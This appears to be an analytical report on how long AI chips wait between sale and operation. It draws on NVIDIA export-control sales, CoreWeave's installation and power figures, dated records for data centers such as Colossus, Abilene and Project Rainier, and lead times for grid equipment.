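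NVIDIA's statements suggest that it expects a shortage of sites to reduce its sales, not just to leave its customers storing unused chips. It warned investors that a lack of data centers, energy or capital could affect its future revenue. It has since agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations for a campus in Ohio that will house its chips for OpenAI. The first buildings there should be ready in NVIDIA's fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028. NVIDIA would have less reason to offer this guarantee if its customers were willing to store chips for years. But even if they were willing to store this generation for a while, NVIDIA would want them to have somewhere to put the next one.

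Export controls give buyers a stronger reason to stockpile, because a chip that is legal today may be unavailable next month. The United States has twice cut off China's access to chips that NVIDIA had designed to comply with earlier rules. The A800 and H800 went on sale in late 2022, and new rules banned them in October 2023. The H20 went on sale in February 2024, and in April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to export the chip.

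H20 sales rose before the cutoff. Analysts cited by Epoch AI estimated that NVIDIA shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 for more than $12 billion, or roughly $1.1 billion a month. NVIDIA sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that included the cutoff, or at least $1.5 billion a month, and more if sales stopped before the quarter ended. The increase could reflect Chinese companies buying ahead of a ban or rising demand for AI. The sales figures don't show how many of the chips went into storage.

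The amount of computing power involved was small. At Epoch AI's average 2025 price of about $11,400, the last quarter's sales amount to some 400,000 chips. The H20 is rated at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.15 H100e, so those chips equal about 60,000 H100e. All the H20s sold since early 2024 equal about 210,000 H100e. If none of them had been installed, the worldwide operational share at the end of September 2025 would have been about one percentage point lower. Uninstalled H20s would have a much larger effect on an estimate of China's computing power alone.

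Hoarding of the A800 and H800 could have had a larger effect in 2023, when the two chips brought in about a fifth of NVIDIA's AI computing revenue. The stock of chips sold has since grown so much that even a large hoard from 2023 would now be a small part of it. New stockpiles from NVIDIA's sales to China would also be small now, because Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1% of its data center revenue in the quarter to July 2026. NVIDIA's forecasts for the following two quarters assumed no revenue from data center computing products in China.

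The April 2025 rule also left NVIDIA with unsold H20s and H20 parts. About half of the $4.5 billion charge, and possibly more, covered components that NVIDIA had promised to buy from suppliers, and the rest covered goods it already held. NVIDIA later recovered $180 million of the charge. Any finished H20 that NVIDIA never sold was fit for use but belonged in neither the count of chips sold nor the count of chips operating.

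## How long cloud companies say installation takes

The cloud company that buys a rack is best placed to know how long the rack takes to start work after it leaves the server maker, but few publish this time. CoreWeave has given the most detail. Its figures range from "within weeks" to about three months, though they aren't directly comparable because they aren't all measured from the same event.

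### CoreWeave's figures

According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that it had a "~3 month installation time" between receiving hardware and earning money from it. Epoch AI says the time had fallen to "within weeks" by late 2025.

The basis for both figures is unclear. On CoreWeave's May 2025 call with investors, chief financial officer Nitin Agrawal mentioned a slide illustrating how its contracts work (Investing.com, *Earnings call transcript*, 2025). If the three-month figure comes from that slide, it may be a planning assumption rather than an average of completed installations. "Within weeks" could mean two weeks or ten. CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), from November, gives no installation time, and much of it concerns a data center that was behind schedule.

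Agrawal was more specific in CoreWeave's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held in May, saying that fitting out a powered shell (a building with live power) takes one to two months on average after CoreWeave receives it. During that time, CoreWeave pays for the lease and electricity and records depreciation on its servers, but the site brings in no revenue. Revenue typically starts by the third month.

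| Date of figure | Time | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | About three months | Hardware arrives | Hardware earns revenue |
| Late 2025 | "Within weeks" | Hardware arrives | Hardware earns revenue |
| May 2026 | One to two months on average | CoreWeave receives a powered shell | Fit-out ends, with revenue by the third month |

CoreWeave may have become faster at installation during 2025. It was among the first companies to install GB200 racks in large numbers, and the faults in those racks were worst early that year. But the figures are also consistent with little change in speed, since one to two months is four to nine weeks, and revenue "by month three" is close to the original three months.

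The starting event matters most when a building is late. The May 2026 figure is measured from receipt of the powered shell, so it leaves out any time that racks spend waiting for a building. Suppose racks arrive on September 1 for a building due the same day, and fit-out takes six weeks. If the building is ready, the racks start running in mid-October. If it is three months late, they start in mid-January, four and a half months after they arrived. Measured from receipt of the shell, the fit-out time is six weeks in both cases.

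CoreWeave also said in that call that it consistently achieves "best-in-class dock-to-live times", without giving a number. Microsoft uses the term too. Taken literally, dock-to-live time runs from a rack's arrival at the data center's loading dock until the rack is in service. It would include a wait inside the building but could exclude weeks spent in a warehouse elsewhere. A percentage improvement in dock-to-live time is little help in estimating the deployment lag unless the company also gives the time in days.

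In May 2025, Agrawal also said that fewer days now passed between CoreWeave paying vendors and putting equipment into service. This isn't evidence of faster installation, because the interval shrank when vendors gave CoreWeave better payment terms. Paying a bill a month later shortens the interval by a month even if the rack arrives and starts running on the same dates as before.

If the stock of chips sold grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, CoreWeave's installation time of one to two months alone keeps 7% to 14% of the stock out of operation. Adding six weeks at the server maker brings the deployment lag to two and a half to three and a half months and lowers the operational share to between 77% and 83%.

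### Active and contracted power

CoreWeave also reports the power capacity of its sites every quarter. Active power is the capacity already in use, and contracted power is the total it has secured, including sites that are not ready yet. The figures below come from the two calls already described, the May 2025 transcript, and CoreWeave's *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) and *Earnings Presentation Q2 2026* (2026).

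| Results for | Active power | Contracted power | Active as a share of contracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 420 MW | About 1.6 GW | 26% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Nearly 470 MW | 2.2 GW | 21% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | About 590 MW | 2.9 GW | 20% |
| First quarter of 2026 | Over 1 GW | Over 3.5 GW | About 29% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.5 GW | About 3.7 GW | 41% |

Most of CoreWeave's contracted power comes from leases on space that developers have yet to finish. CoreWeave doesn't need chips until a building is nearly ready, so it doesn't follow that 59% of its chips were idle in June 2026. In May 2026, the company expected most of its contracted power to come online by the end of 2027.

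CoreWeave's accounts confirm that it could not have bought chips for all this capacity. In September 2025, its contracted power exceeded its active power by 2.3 GW. Using that much power would take about 14,500 GB300 racks, which would cost $43 billion at $3 million each. If a third of the power went to cooling and electrical losses, the racks would still cost about $29 billion. CoreWeave had only $6.9 billion of construction in progress at the time, an item that covers all its infrastructure not yet in service.

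More than 1 GW of the contracted power also had no customer yet. CoreWeave says it generally commits to buying computing equipment only after a customer signs a multiyear contract that covers the cost, so it had little reason to own chips for that capacity.

A new lease raises contracted power immediately. Between June 30 and August 11, 2026, CoreWeave added about 500 MW of contracted power, bringing the total to 4.2 GW. If active power stayed at 1.5 GW over those six weeks, its share of the total fell from 41% to 36% even though no racks went out of use. The figures for contracted and active power are more useful for measuring how long it takes to get sites ready. CoreWeave had contracts for 1.6 GW in the spring of 2025, and its active power approached that level more than a year later. That delay is mostly construction time, and a chip could arrive near the end of it.

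Active power is a better guide to the stock of operating chips, but it may overstate it. In the second quarter of 2025, CoreWeave's revenue was $1.21 billion, or about $2.7 million per megawatt of average active power. A year later, it was $2.58 billion, or about $2.1 million per megawatt. If each megawatt that customers were using still earned $2.7 million, only about 950 MW of the average 1,250 MW of active power was earning revenue.

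CoreWeave's active power probably passed 950 MW around the end of February 2026, about two and a half months before the middle of that quarter. This fits Agrawal's account that revenue arrives by the third month. The check is rough because the mix of chips and contracts also changed over the year, and newer contracts may earn less per megawatt.

### The late data center of 2025

In late 2025, CoreWeave had servers on their way to a data center that wasn't ready for them. In November, it cut its 2025 revenue forecast to between $5.05 billion and $5.15 billion, from the $5.15 billion to $5.35 billion it had forecast in August. Fortune (2025) reported that chief executive Michael Intrator blamed temporary delays at an outside data center developer. Actual revenue for the year was $5.13 billion, within the lower range.

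CoreWeave cut the midpoint of its annual revenue forecast by only 3%, but the fourth-quarter revenue implied by its forecasts fell 13%, from about $1.78 billion in August to $1.54 billion in November. Third-quarter revenue had been higher than expected, which offset part of the shortfall in the annual figure.

The equipment figures changed much more. CoreWeave cut its planned capital expenditure for 2025 from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, but it had not canceled the purchases. It counts equipment as construction in progress, not capital expenditure, until the equipment enters service. Agrawal expected most of the reduction to reappear as construction in progress, because infrastructure was "waiting to be deployed" once the powered shells arrived. Construction in progress had already risen by $2.8 billion in the third quarter, which he called a direct result of the delay.

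Even if the whole $2.8 billion had been finished GB200 racks, they would have held about 170,000 H100e, or 1% of the H100e sold worldwide by the end of September. In total, CoreWeave cut its planned spending by about $8.5 billion at the midpoint of its range. If all of that had been idle racks at the end of the year, they would have held about 520,000 H100e, or under 3% of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI estimates vendors had sold by then. The true amount was probably well below this, because some of the money was for other equipment. CoreWeave's capital expenditure for 2025 was also about $14.9 billion, above its November range, so it put more equipment into service by December than it had expected.

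Most of the affected equipment waited for months. CoreWeave expected to make up most of the delay in the first quarter of 2026, which would add roughly three months to the usual fit-out time. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026), citing The Information, reports that by January CoreWeave had brought more than 16,000 GPUs online in Denton, where the developer Core Scientific was converting a site for OpenAI's work. The article identifies Denton as a project whose delay CoreWeave had acknowledged the previous quarter, although Intrator had declined to name the developer. If the GPUs were GB300s, they would need about 35 MW of IT power.

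CoreWeave cut its planned capital expenditure by $8.5 billion, or 40%, but lowered its target for active power at the end of 2025 by only about 6%, from over 900 MW to over 850 MW. If the $8.5 billion had all been for racks, they would have needed about 450 MW. The power target may have fallen by less because other sites gained power sooner than planned, or because CoreWeave counts a site as active before all its servers are in service. In either case, an analyst who looked only at active power would have missed most of the waiting equipment.

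Construction in progress can also leave out some servers that aren't yet operating. Agrawal's May 2026 description of fit-out implies that CoreWeave moves servers out of construction in progress and begins to depreciate them before customers can use them.

### Buying servers late

A company can avoid long waits by ordering servers only when the building is well advanced. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has said that buildings need funding about two years ahead but servers only months ahead. An operator on this schedule can monitor construction for more than a year before committing to most of the cost. If its buildings are on time, the delay between shipping chips and running them should be short, though Amazon has also had racks in storage.

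Servers can come later because obtaining them takes less time than building a data center. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes very roughly half a year. Meta, for example, faced a six-month lead time when it added 10,000 of NVIDIA's older A100 GPUs to a research cluster. These lead times don't measure the deployment lag because they start with the order, and most of the wait comes before the vendor has recognized any revenue.

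A construction delay can leave chips idle if the operator learns of it after ordering the servers. Suppose an operator plans to order servers six months before a building is due. If the developer reports a three-month delay before the order is placed, the operator can order three months later and no servers have to wait. If the developer reports it two months before the due date, the servers are already in production or in transit, and the operator may have to store them for most of the three months.

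CoreWeave's experience in 2025 looks like the second case. On August 12 it still forecast more than 900 MW of active power and at least $20 billion of capital expenditure by the end of the year. It announced the delay on November 10. With a lead time of half a year, it would have ordered the servers for the delayed sites well before August.

CoreWeave's loans give it a reason to take delivery of racks late. CoreWeave says that most of its term debt comes from loans it draws on only as data centers go into operation. If racks arrive early, it has to pay for them another way, such as with its own cash or credit from server makers.

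Component shortages lead operators to order earlier. Intrator said in May 2026 that some components had been in acute shortage for six to nine months, and that CoreWeave already has purchase orders when it sets the price of a customer's contract. Ordering early leaves an operator less room to adjust if a building falls behind schedule, though it doesn't by itself lengthen the deployment lag.

An operator with many sites can also send racks to a different building, but only if that building has spare power and cooling. CoreWeave had 51 active data centers by June 2026, and Intrator has said the company builds its infrastructure so that it can be moved from one customer to another. In November 2025, he described powered shells as the industry's main bottleneck and expected the problem to last for the foreseeable future, so spare space was probably scarce.

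### Fast companies and slow sites

CoreWeave's figures may not be typical of the industry. The company specializes in AI clusters and is often among the first to install NVIDIA's new systems. Larger cloud companies have more sites and more kinds of hardware, including chips of their own design. Companies that install slowly also have little reason to publish their times. People who model the industry's computing power still rely on CoreWeave's experience when choosing a lag, because they lack other disclosures.

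CoreWeave also has a commercial interest in appearing fast, since it presents speed as a reason to choose it over larger rivals. The one-to-two-month figure is somewhat more credible than a sales claim, because Agrawal gave it to investors to explain why CoreWeave's adjusted operating margin had fallen to 1% in the first quarter of 2026. He said sites were incurring costs before they earned revenue. A longer fit-out time would have explained the low margin just as well.

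CoreWeave has a financial incentive to install chips quickly. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Intrator as saying that near-term capacity "remains effectively sold out". At about $2.1 million of revenue per megawatt per quarter, opening a 100 MW site a month late delays about $70 million of revenue. CoreWeave is therefore unlikely to leave working racks unused by choice, but racks could still sit unused if a developer finishes a building late.

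CoreWeave doesn't say whether its average is over sites or over megawatts, which affects how much the slow sites count. Suppose a company opens nine 20 MW sites after six weeks each and one 200 MW site after six months. The average is about two months per site but nearly four months per megawatt. If the stock of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year and chips keep arriving in these proportions, using the per-site average gives an operational share of 86%, but the true share is 76%, ignoring any delay at the server maker.

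Single large sites have mattered this much at CoreWeave, which had 590 MW of active power in November 2025, when Intrator spoke of adding 200 or 300 MW at a time. He expected each delay to matter less as the company grew, and said that a delay of a week or two at a 100 MW site would not be material once CoreWeave had built out its full 2.9 GW. That is true of CoreWeave's total revenue if delays at different sites are independent, but the same shortage of electrical equipment or construction workers could hold up many developers at once. Intrator called the shortage of powered shells "systemic".

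## Dated records of individual sites

Dates from individual data centers help check the averages that companies give. The last part of the deployment lag is the time from when racks reach a building to when users begin running work on them. Few sites have both dates, because companies announce clusters that are running and seldom mention when the hardware arrived.

The table covers xAI's two Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee; the Abilene campus in Texas, where Oracle runs chips for OpenAI; and Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses. It also includes Aurora, a US government supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. "Full use" means all the chips in that phase were available, and a blank cell means there is no published date.

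| Site and phase | First racks delivered | First use | Full use | Source of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first 100,000 GPUs | | August 2024 | September 2024 | Epoch AI's timeline, company statements |
| Colossus 1, second 100,000 | | | About February 2025 | Company statements |
| Colossus 2, first 110,000 | | | By October 2025 | Satellite image, matched to a chip count in a company filing |
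| Colossus 2, next 110,000 | | | By April 2026 | Same |
| Colossus 2, next 220,000 or more | | | By June 2026 | Same, with estimates of cooling and power |
| Abilene, Building 1 | June 2025 | By September 2025 | Late September 2025 | Racks and first use: developer's statement. Full use: estimate from a satellite image |
| Abilene, Building 2 | | | About December 2025 | State building filing, satellite images |
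| Abilene, Buildings 3–6 | | | By September 2026 | Oracle's statement |
| Abilene, Buildings 7–8 | | | About November 2026 | Estimate from earlier buildings |
| Project Rainier, Buildings 1–7 | | | Between June and October 2025 | June: estimate from finished roofs. October: Amazon's statement |
| Project Rainier, Buildings 8–16 | | | December 2025 to March 2026 | Estimates from satellite images |
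| Project Rainier, Buildings 17–18 | | | About October 2026 | Rule of thumb |
| Aurora | (Last hardware installed June 2023) | | January 2025 | Laboratory's statements |

Only Building 1 at Abilene has both a delivery date and a date of full use, and the second of those is an estimate.

### Colossus 1 and 2

According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, work on xAI's first data center began around April 24, 2024, in a former Electrolux building. The site was running the equivalent of about 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips by August 11 and 100,000 by September 2.

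SpaceX says in its *S-1/A*, a prospectus for its 2026 stock offering, that it brought this first cluster online in 122 days, but it doesn't say when the count starts. Counting back from September 2 gives May 3, nine days after Epoch AI's date for the start of construction, so the 122 days probably cover almost the whole conversion of the factory. The GPUs could have arrived at any point in that period, and most probably came near the end, so four months is a loose upper limit on how long they waited at the site.

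The date for the second 100,000 GPUs comes from Musk's statements and from a February 17, 2025, company report that jobs were running on more than 150,000 GPUs. It is unclear how many were running in between. Epoch AI assumes that 40% to 95% of the second batch was running at the end of 2024.

Some of Colossus 1's chips may also have stopped operating temporarily. Epoch AI lowers its estimate of the site's computing power from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e for the period from September 17 to November 7, 2025, when xAI was replacing air-cooled chillers with cooling towers and finishing a third substation. If that is right, 24% of it was out of use for seven weeks. Subtracting recent sales from total sales to account for the deployment lag would miss such an outage, because these chips had already entered service.

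Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes its chip counts from SpaceX's filing and its dates from satellite images. It reports that land clearing began on February 28, 2025. By September 8, the site had 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, but the gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi were not fully connected. They appeared connected in an image from October 19, which Epoch AI matched to the first cluster in the filing, with about 110,000 GB200 GPUs drawing 210 MW. Epoch AI matched an image from April 6, 2026, to the next cluster, with 110,000 GB300s, and estimates that at least 220,000 more GB300s were running by June 15.

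SpaceX says the first of these clusters took 91 days. Ninety-one days before October 19 is July 20, almost five months after land clearing began. So the count must start at a later stage of the work than it did for Colossus 1, unless the cluster opened well before October. If it starts when the first racks arrived, it would directly measure the time from first delivery to full use, but it could equally start with electrical work in an empty hall.

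SpaceX says the next cluster took 64 days "following the initial cluster". If those days began when the first cluster opened, the next one was running around December 22, 2025, 15 weeks earlier than Epoch AI's date. The cluster has 278,000 H100e of capacity, or about 1.4% of the computing power that vendors had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI prefers the later date because capacity in its model is still at the first cluster's level in mid-January, though it gives a one-in-three chance that part of the new cluster was running by New Year.

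SpaceX has also reported 1.0 GW of "nameplate" compute capacity for March 31, 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites together had only 830 MW of IT power a week later. A nameplate figure may include racks that are installed but not yet running, so it doesn't show when the cluster opened.

Colossus 2 has continued to grow. A later ranking by Epoch AI puts it at 1.475 million H100e, up from 1.112 million in June.

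### Abilene

The developer Crusoe began building the Abilene campus in June 2024. In March 2025, it planned to energize the first two buildings by mid-2025 and complete six more by mid-2026, according to insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025). On September 30, Crusoe (2025) announced that it had energized both buildings within a year of starting construction. It also said that Oracle had begun delivering GB200 racks in June and that the campus was running early training and inference workloads.

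Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that Building 1 was fully operational, with about 50,000 GPUs, around September 26. The first rack had arrived in June, 88 to 117 days earlier depending on the exact day.

The average wait per rack was shorter than that. Fifty thousand GPUs fill about 700 racks, which would have arrived over many weeks. If deliveries were spread evenly from mid-June to September 26 and no rack started running until the last day, the average wait would be about seven weeks. If Oracle put each rack into service two weeks after it arrived, the average would be two weeks, but the first and last dates would be almost the same. Crusoe's mention of early workloads suggests that at least some racks started running before the building was full. Even the seven-week figure would fit CoreWeave's account of its own installation times, but neither figure includes the server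 maker's work.

The September date is also partly an assumption. The satellite image showed a finished building with cars parked neatly outside, and Epoch AI judged that three months was long enough to fill it with racks. Using Abilene as evidence for a three-month ramp-up is therefore partly circular.

An announcement that a building has been energized may not mean that its chips are running. Crusoe had energized Building 2 by about June 2025, but the building still looked unfinished in late September. Epoch AI puts full operation at December 24, which is the completion date in a state filing for the fit-out of four data halls.

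Oracle's statements in 2026 provide a check on some of the later estimates. Epoch AI estimated that Buildings 3 and 4 were running by May 23, which would have brought the campus to half its final capacity. In June, Oracle said it had delivered 42% of capacity and would deliver another 35% within three months, according to The Next Web's *Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centres in a single year*. By September 10 it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 75% of capacity, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, just short of the 77% it had scheduled.

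The GPU numbers match those percentages. Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs at Abilene from June to August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous three months, which implies about 69,000 from March to May. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* implies 50,400 GPUs per building. Adding the 69,000 to the GPUs in the first two buildings gives about 170,000, or 42% of the campus, and the next 131,000 raise that to 75%. So Epoch AI's chip count appears to be right, but its date in May was too early for about 32,000 GPUs, or 8% of the campus.

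Oracle uses "delivered" for capacity it has handed to its customer, and Epoch AI takes this to mean that the chips are installed and ready. The statements therefore show when the lag ended, but the arrival dates of the racks in these later buildings are still not public.

Oracle gave no date for Buildings 7 and 8. Epoch AI estimates that both were running by November 1, because Building 8 looked in March 2026 the way Building 3 had in September 2025, and Building 3 supposedly opened seven months later, in April 2026. But Epoch AI's own timeline puts Building 3's opening in late May, which would move the estimate to mid-November.

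Early plans for the site underestimated both the construction time and the number of GPUs. The last buildings missed the mid-2026 target by several months. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene* reported a plan for 64,000 GB200s by the end of 2026. Even if each of those was a module with two GPUs, Oracle had delivered more than twice as many GPUs by September.

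### Project Rainier

Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, runs on the company's own Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists the first seven buildings as operational on June 23, 2025, because their roofs had been complete for more than five months. The first confirmation came on October 17, when the head of Amazon's cloud division said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were already running there. Amazon formally activated the site later that month, with seven buildings and nearly 500,000 chips, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025).

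The buildings could have reached full use at any time between those dates, or some could have opened earlier than others. This leaves almost four months of uncertainty about when about 300,000 H100e came into use, which is as long as many estimates of the whole deployment lag.

The opening dates for later phases depend on similar judgments. The roof of Building 11 was complete by May 10, 2025, so a five-month rule would have put its opening in October. Epoch AI instead waited for signs of finished generators and roof vents, and puts the opening of Buildings 8 to 11 on December 23. It puts the opening of Buildings 12 to 16 on March 23, 2026, just under six months after an image showed the last of their roofs complete. For Buildings 17 and 18 it allowed about nine months, because the surrounding generators and cooling were still under construction in June 2026. This gives an opening date of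 October 19 and a campus total of 818,000 H100e.

These intervals don't measure how long chips waited. Amazon could have installed Trainium2 servers in the last few weeks before a building opened or stored them for months beforehand. Amazon designs Trainium for its own data centers, so there is also no sale to a cloud company to mark the start of the wait.

### Aurora

Commissioning can take much longer when a machine has a new design. Intel and Argonne announced in June 2023 that they had installed the last of Aurora's 10,624 blades, or servers. The machine has 63,744 Intel GPUs of a type no one had used on this scale before. Argonne submitted a benchmark result from about half of the system to the Top500 ranking of supercomputers in November 2023, and one from 87% of it in May 2024. It opened the machine to researchers worldwide in January 2025, 19 months after the last blade went in.

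Some research teams used parts of Aurora before then, so its GPUs were not all idle for 19 months. A public laboratory also puts a new machine through formal acceptance before opening it fully, while a company can start work on whichever racks are ready. Aurora is more useful for showing what can happen with the first large installation of a new chip than for predicting delays with the hundreds of near-identical NVIDIA racks that follow. The early GB200 racks had similar problems, though operators resolved them faster.

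### How satellite images and permits produce a date

For most of these sites, the date of operation comes from Epoch AI, which combines satellite images with permits, company statements and sometimes drone footage. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the process. Analysts first look for land clearing, roofs and finished buildings. They then count the cooling units outside, because AI chips produce so much heat that the equipment is usually visible from above. A statistical model converts the size and number of fans into cooling capacity, and from that into power:

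IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies, lighting and other equipment. When the result matches the power needed by a known number of chips, as with the clusters at Colossus 2, Epoch AI can date the cluster from the image.

The model's error limits which changes it can detect. Epoch AI says its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The second cluster at Colossus 2 roughly doubled the site's IT power, a change large enough to detect. The 30,000 GPUs that xAI added to Colossus 1 in July 2025 raised IT power by only 22%, so dating them requires a company statement. The apparent outage that autumn was about the same size but is somewhat easier to detect, because images show chillers disappearing. However, xAI could have kept more GPUs running than the remaining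 equipment suggests.

Analysts can also misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, so the model doesn't work for them. This is why the dates for Project Rainier depend heavily on roofs and generators.

Dates taken from images can be too late or too early. The entries for Colossus 2 on January 13 and April 6, 2026, are 83 days apart, so a cluster that opened soon after the first image could be recorded almost 12 weeks late. A building can also look finished before its racks are running. Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete on March 24, but Oracle's figures imply that about two-thirds of one building's GPUs were unavailable at the end of May.

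Permits and building filings show planned dates, which can slip. A filing listed Building 4 at Abilene as due by March 24, but the building wasn't fully in use until at least two months later. The December date for Building 2 comes from the same kind of document but is better supported, because Oracle's delivery figures imply that customers already had about 100,000 GPUs at the campus before March 2026, enough to fill two buildings.

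Company statements are usually the best evidence that chips are running, but they can take time to reach a database. Oracle said on September 10, 2026, that six buildings in Abilene had been handed over to its customer, but Epoch AI did not raise its figure for the campus from 509,000 to 764,000 H100 equivalents until October 28. Anyone who used the database to add up operating sites in early October would have missed a third of the campus's working GPUs.

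Outsiders may find it hard to repeat these judgments. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch AI publishes its methodology but does not explain in detail how to analyze the images.

When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it infers them from what the owner was buying, assuming a lag of one quarter between sale and deployment. Using the inferred chip type as evidence for a one-quarter lag would therefore be circular. This problem doesn't affect the main clusters at Colossus, because xAI and SpaceX have disclosed which chips they contain.

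### Famous sites and ordinary ones

Epoch AI gives priority to the largest data centers and says that it misses many below 100 MW, so the sites with good records are not a random sample. As of December 3, 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) built an earlier dataset for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* using public reports on about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. They estimated that these systems represented 10% to 20% of existing capacity. They recorded when each system first became operational, but not how long its chips had been waiting.

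Sites tend to become well known because they were unusually fast or troubled. SpaceX publicizes its 122 days because it considers speed a competitive advantage, and it contrasts them with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100 MW data center. However, SpaceX converted an existing factory, while the benchmark is for construction on empty land, and both figures are mostly building time. CoreWeave's late site in Denton became news because the delay forced the company to cut its revenue forecast. A 30 MW data center that opens three weeks late attracts no attention, so the published cases probably exaggerate how much lags vary. Their average could be above or below the industry's.

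Large sites also open in phases, and each phase has its own lag. At Abilene, the first racks arrived in June 2025 and the last buildings probably opened in November 2026, 17 months later. Every chip there may have waited much less than that. Epoch AI believes that the later buildings contain GB300-generation GPUs, which server makers began shipping only in the summer of 2025, after the first racks had arrived. If the sold stock was growing 2.5 times a year, mistaking the 17 months for the deployment lag would give an operational share of 27%, compared with 80% for a lag of one quarter.

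A better estimate would measure the lag for each building separately and weight it by computing power. That requires a delivery date for each building, but the only public delivery date is for the first racks on the campus. The dates for the other buildings show how quickly capacity became available, but not whether the racks arrived just in time or had spent months in a warehouse.

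## Comparing chip power demand with data center capacity

A site that isn't ready when its racks arrive often lacks power or cooling. Chips' power needs are fairly well known, so an analyst can compare the total power needed by all chips sold with the power capacity of AI data centers. If the chips need much more power than the data centers have, some chips may be waiting to be turned on.

### Why sites wait for power and cooling

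A utility has to agree to supply a data center and may first have to build power lines or power plants. A substation with large transformers then lowers the voltage, and switchgear divides the supply into circuits that operators can shut off separately. Late equipment at any stage can leave a finished data hall without electricity.

The grid connection can take the longest. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put the wait at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry. One cause is a shortage of power plants. In PJM, a grid that serves much of the eastern United States, utilities have promised large customers three times as much power as the new plants likely to be built can dependably supply, according to a Wood Mackenzie analysis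 summarized by the American Public Power Association.

Transformers are scarce too. Demand for the kind used in substations rose 116% between 2019 and 2025, and demand for generator step-up transformers, which connect power plants to the grid, rose 274%, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in pv magazine USA (2026). Factories are slow to expand, and a plant that Hitachi Energy announced in September 2025 for South Boston, Virginia, isn't expected to open until 2028. A single component can also delay a transformer, and suppliers quote delivery times of three to five years for one type of insulated connector.

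Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* gives average lead times for this equipment in the second quarter of 2025, and Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives minimums. *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026) quotes a figure for power and cooling equipment from Anton McGonnell, an executive at the chip company SambaNova.

| What the operator needs | Lead time | Source |
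|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of GPUs | About 6 months | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks on average | Wood Mackenzie |
| A data center | 1–2 years | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| Power and cooling equipment | 18–24 months | Anthony, November 2026 |
| Power transformers | Over 12 months for most, over 24 for the largest | Rystad Energy |
| Power transformers | 128 weeks on average | Wood Mackenzie |
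| Generator step-up transformers | 143 weeks on average | Wood Mackenzie |
| A very large power plant | 2–3 years | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| High-capacity transformers | Up to 4 years | PwC analysts in pv magazine USA, May 2026 |
| Grid connection in several metropolitan areas | 7–10 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues, June 2026 |

The transformer figures are compatible, since Wood Mackenzie's 128 weeks, about two and a half years, is an average and PwC's four years is the longest wait. McGonnell has a commercial reason to stress delays, because SambaNova sells air-cooled racks that fit into existing buildings, but his range is in line with the others.

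Large operators now order transformers and switchgear well before construction begins and order servers much later, so a four-year lead time for a transformer doesn't mean that chips wait four years.

Some developers avoid the grid by generating power on site, which causes delays of its own. Oracle and the developer STACK planned two gas-fired power systems for a campus in New Mexico. Each was to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules, but state regulators calculated that one could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. The regulators received about 7,155 comments and ordered a public hearing. In April 2026, Oracle withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells. These still need a new gas pipeline, which the state had already refused to let cross its land.

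Forecasts for this campus differ by years. In June, Oracle expected to hand over capacity in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects completion in 2028, and Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029. Even a delay until 2029 may leave few chips idle if Oracle orders its servers late.

A delay near the end of construction is more likely to leave hardware idle. In March 2025, the developer DataOne planned to finish the first 50 MW of a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius in four months. The shell went up quickly, but some suppliers delivered late, and the electrical and cooling work took much longer. About 25 MW was ready in October. A satellite image from December 15 showed workers still installing the chillers for the other 25 MW, which was unusable without them. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that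 DataOne finished the job in January or February 2026.

The date Nebius received its racks isn't public. If the racks for the second 25 MW had arrived by September, when DataOne said the building was almost ready, around 11,000 GB300 GPUs would have gone unused for four or five months.

Several buildings at Denton, the delayed CoreWeave site, also still had no chillers in late October 2025. The developer had blamed the delay on permits, weather, construction problems, and a redesign of the site's infrastructure after changes to the GB200.

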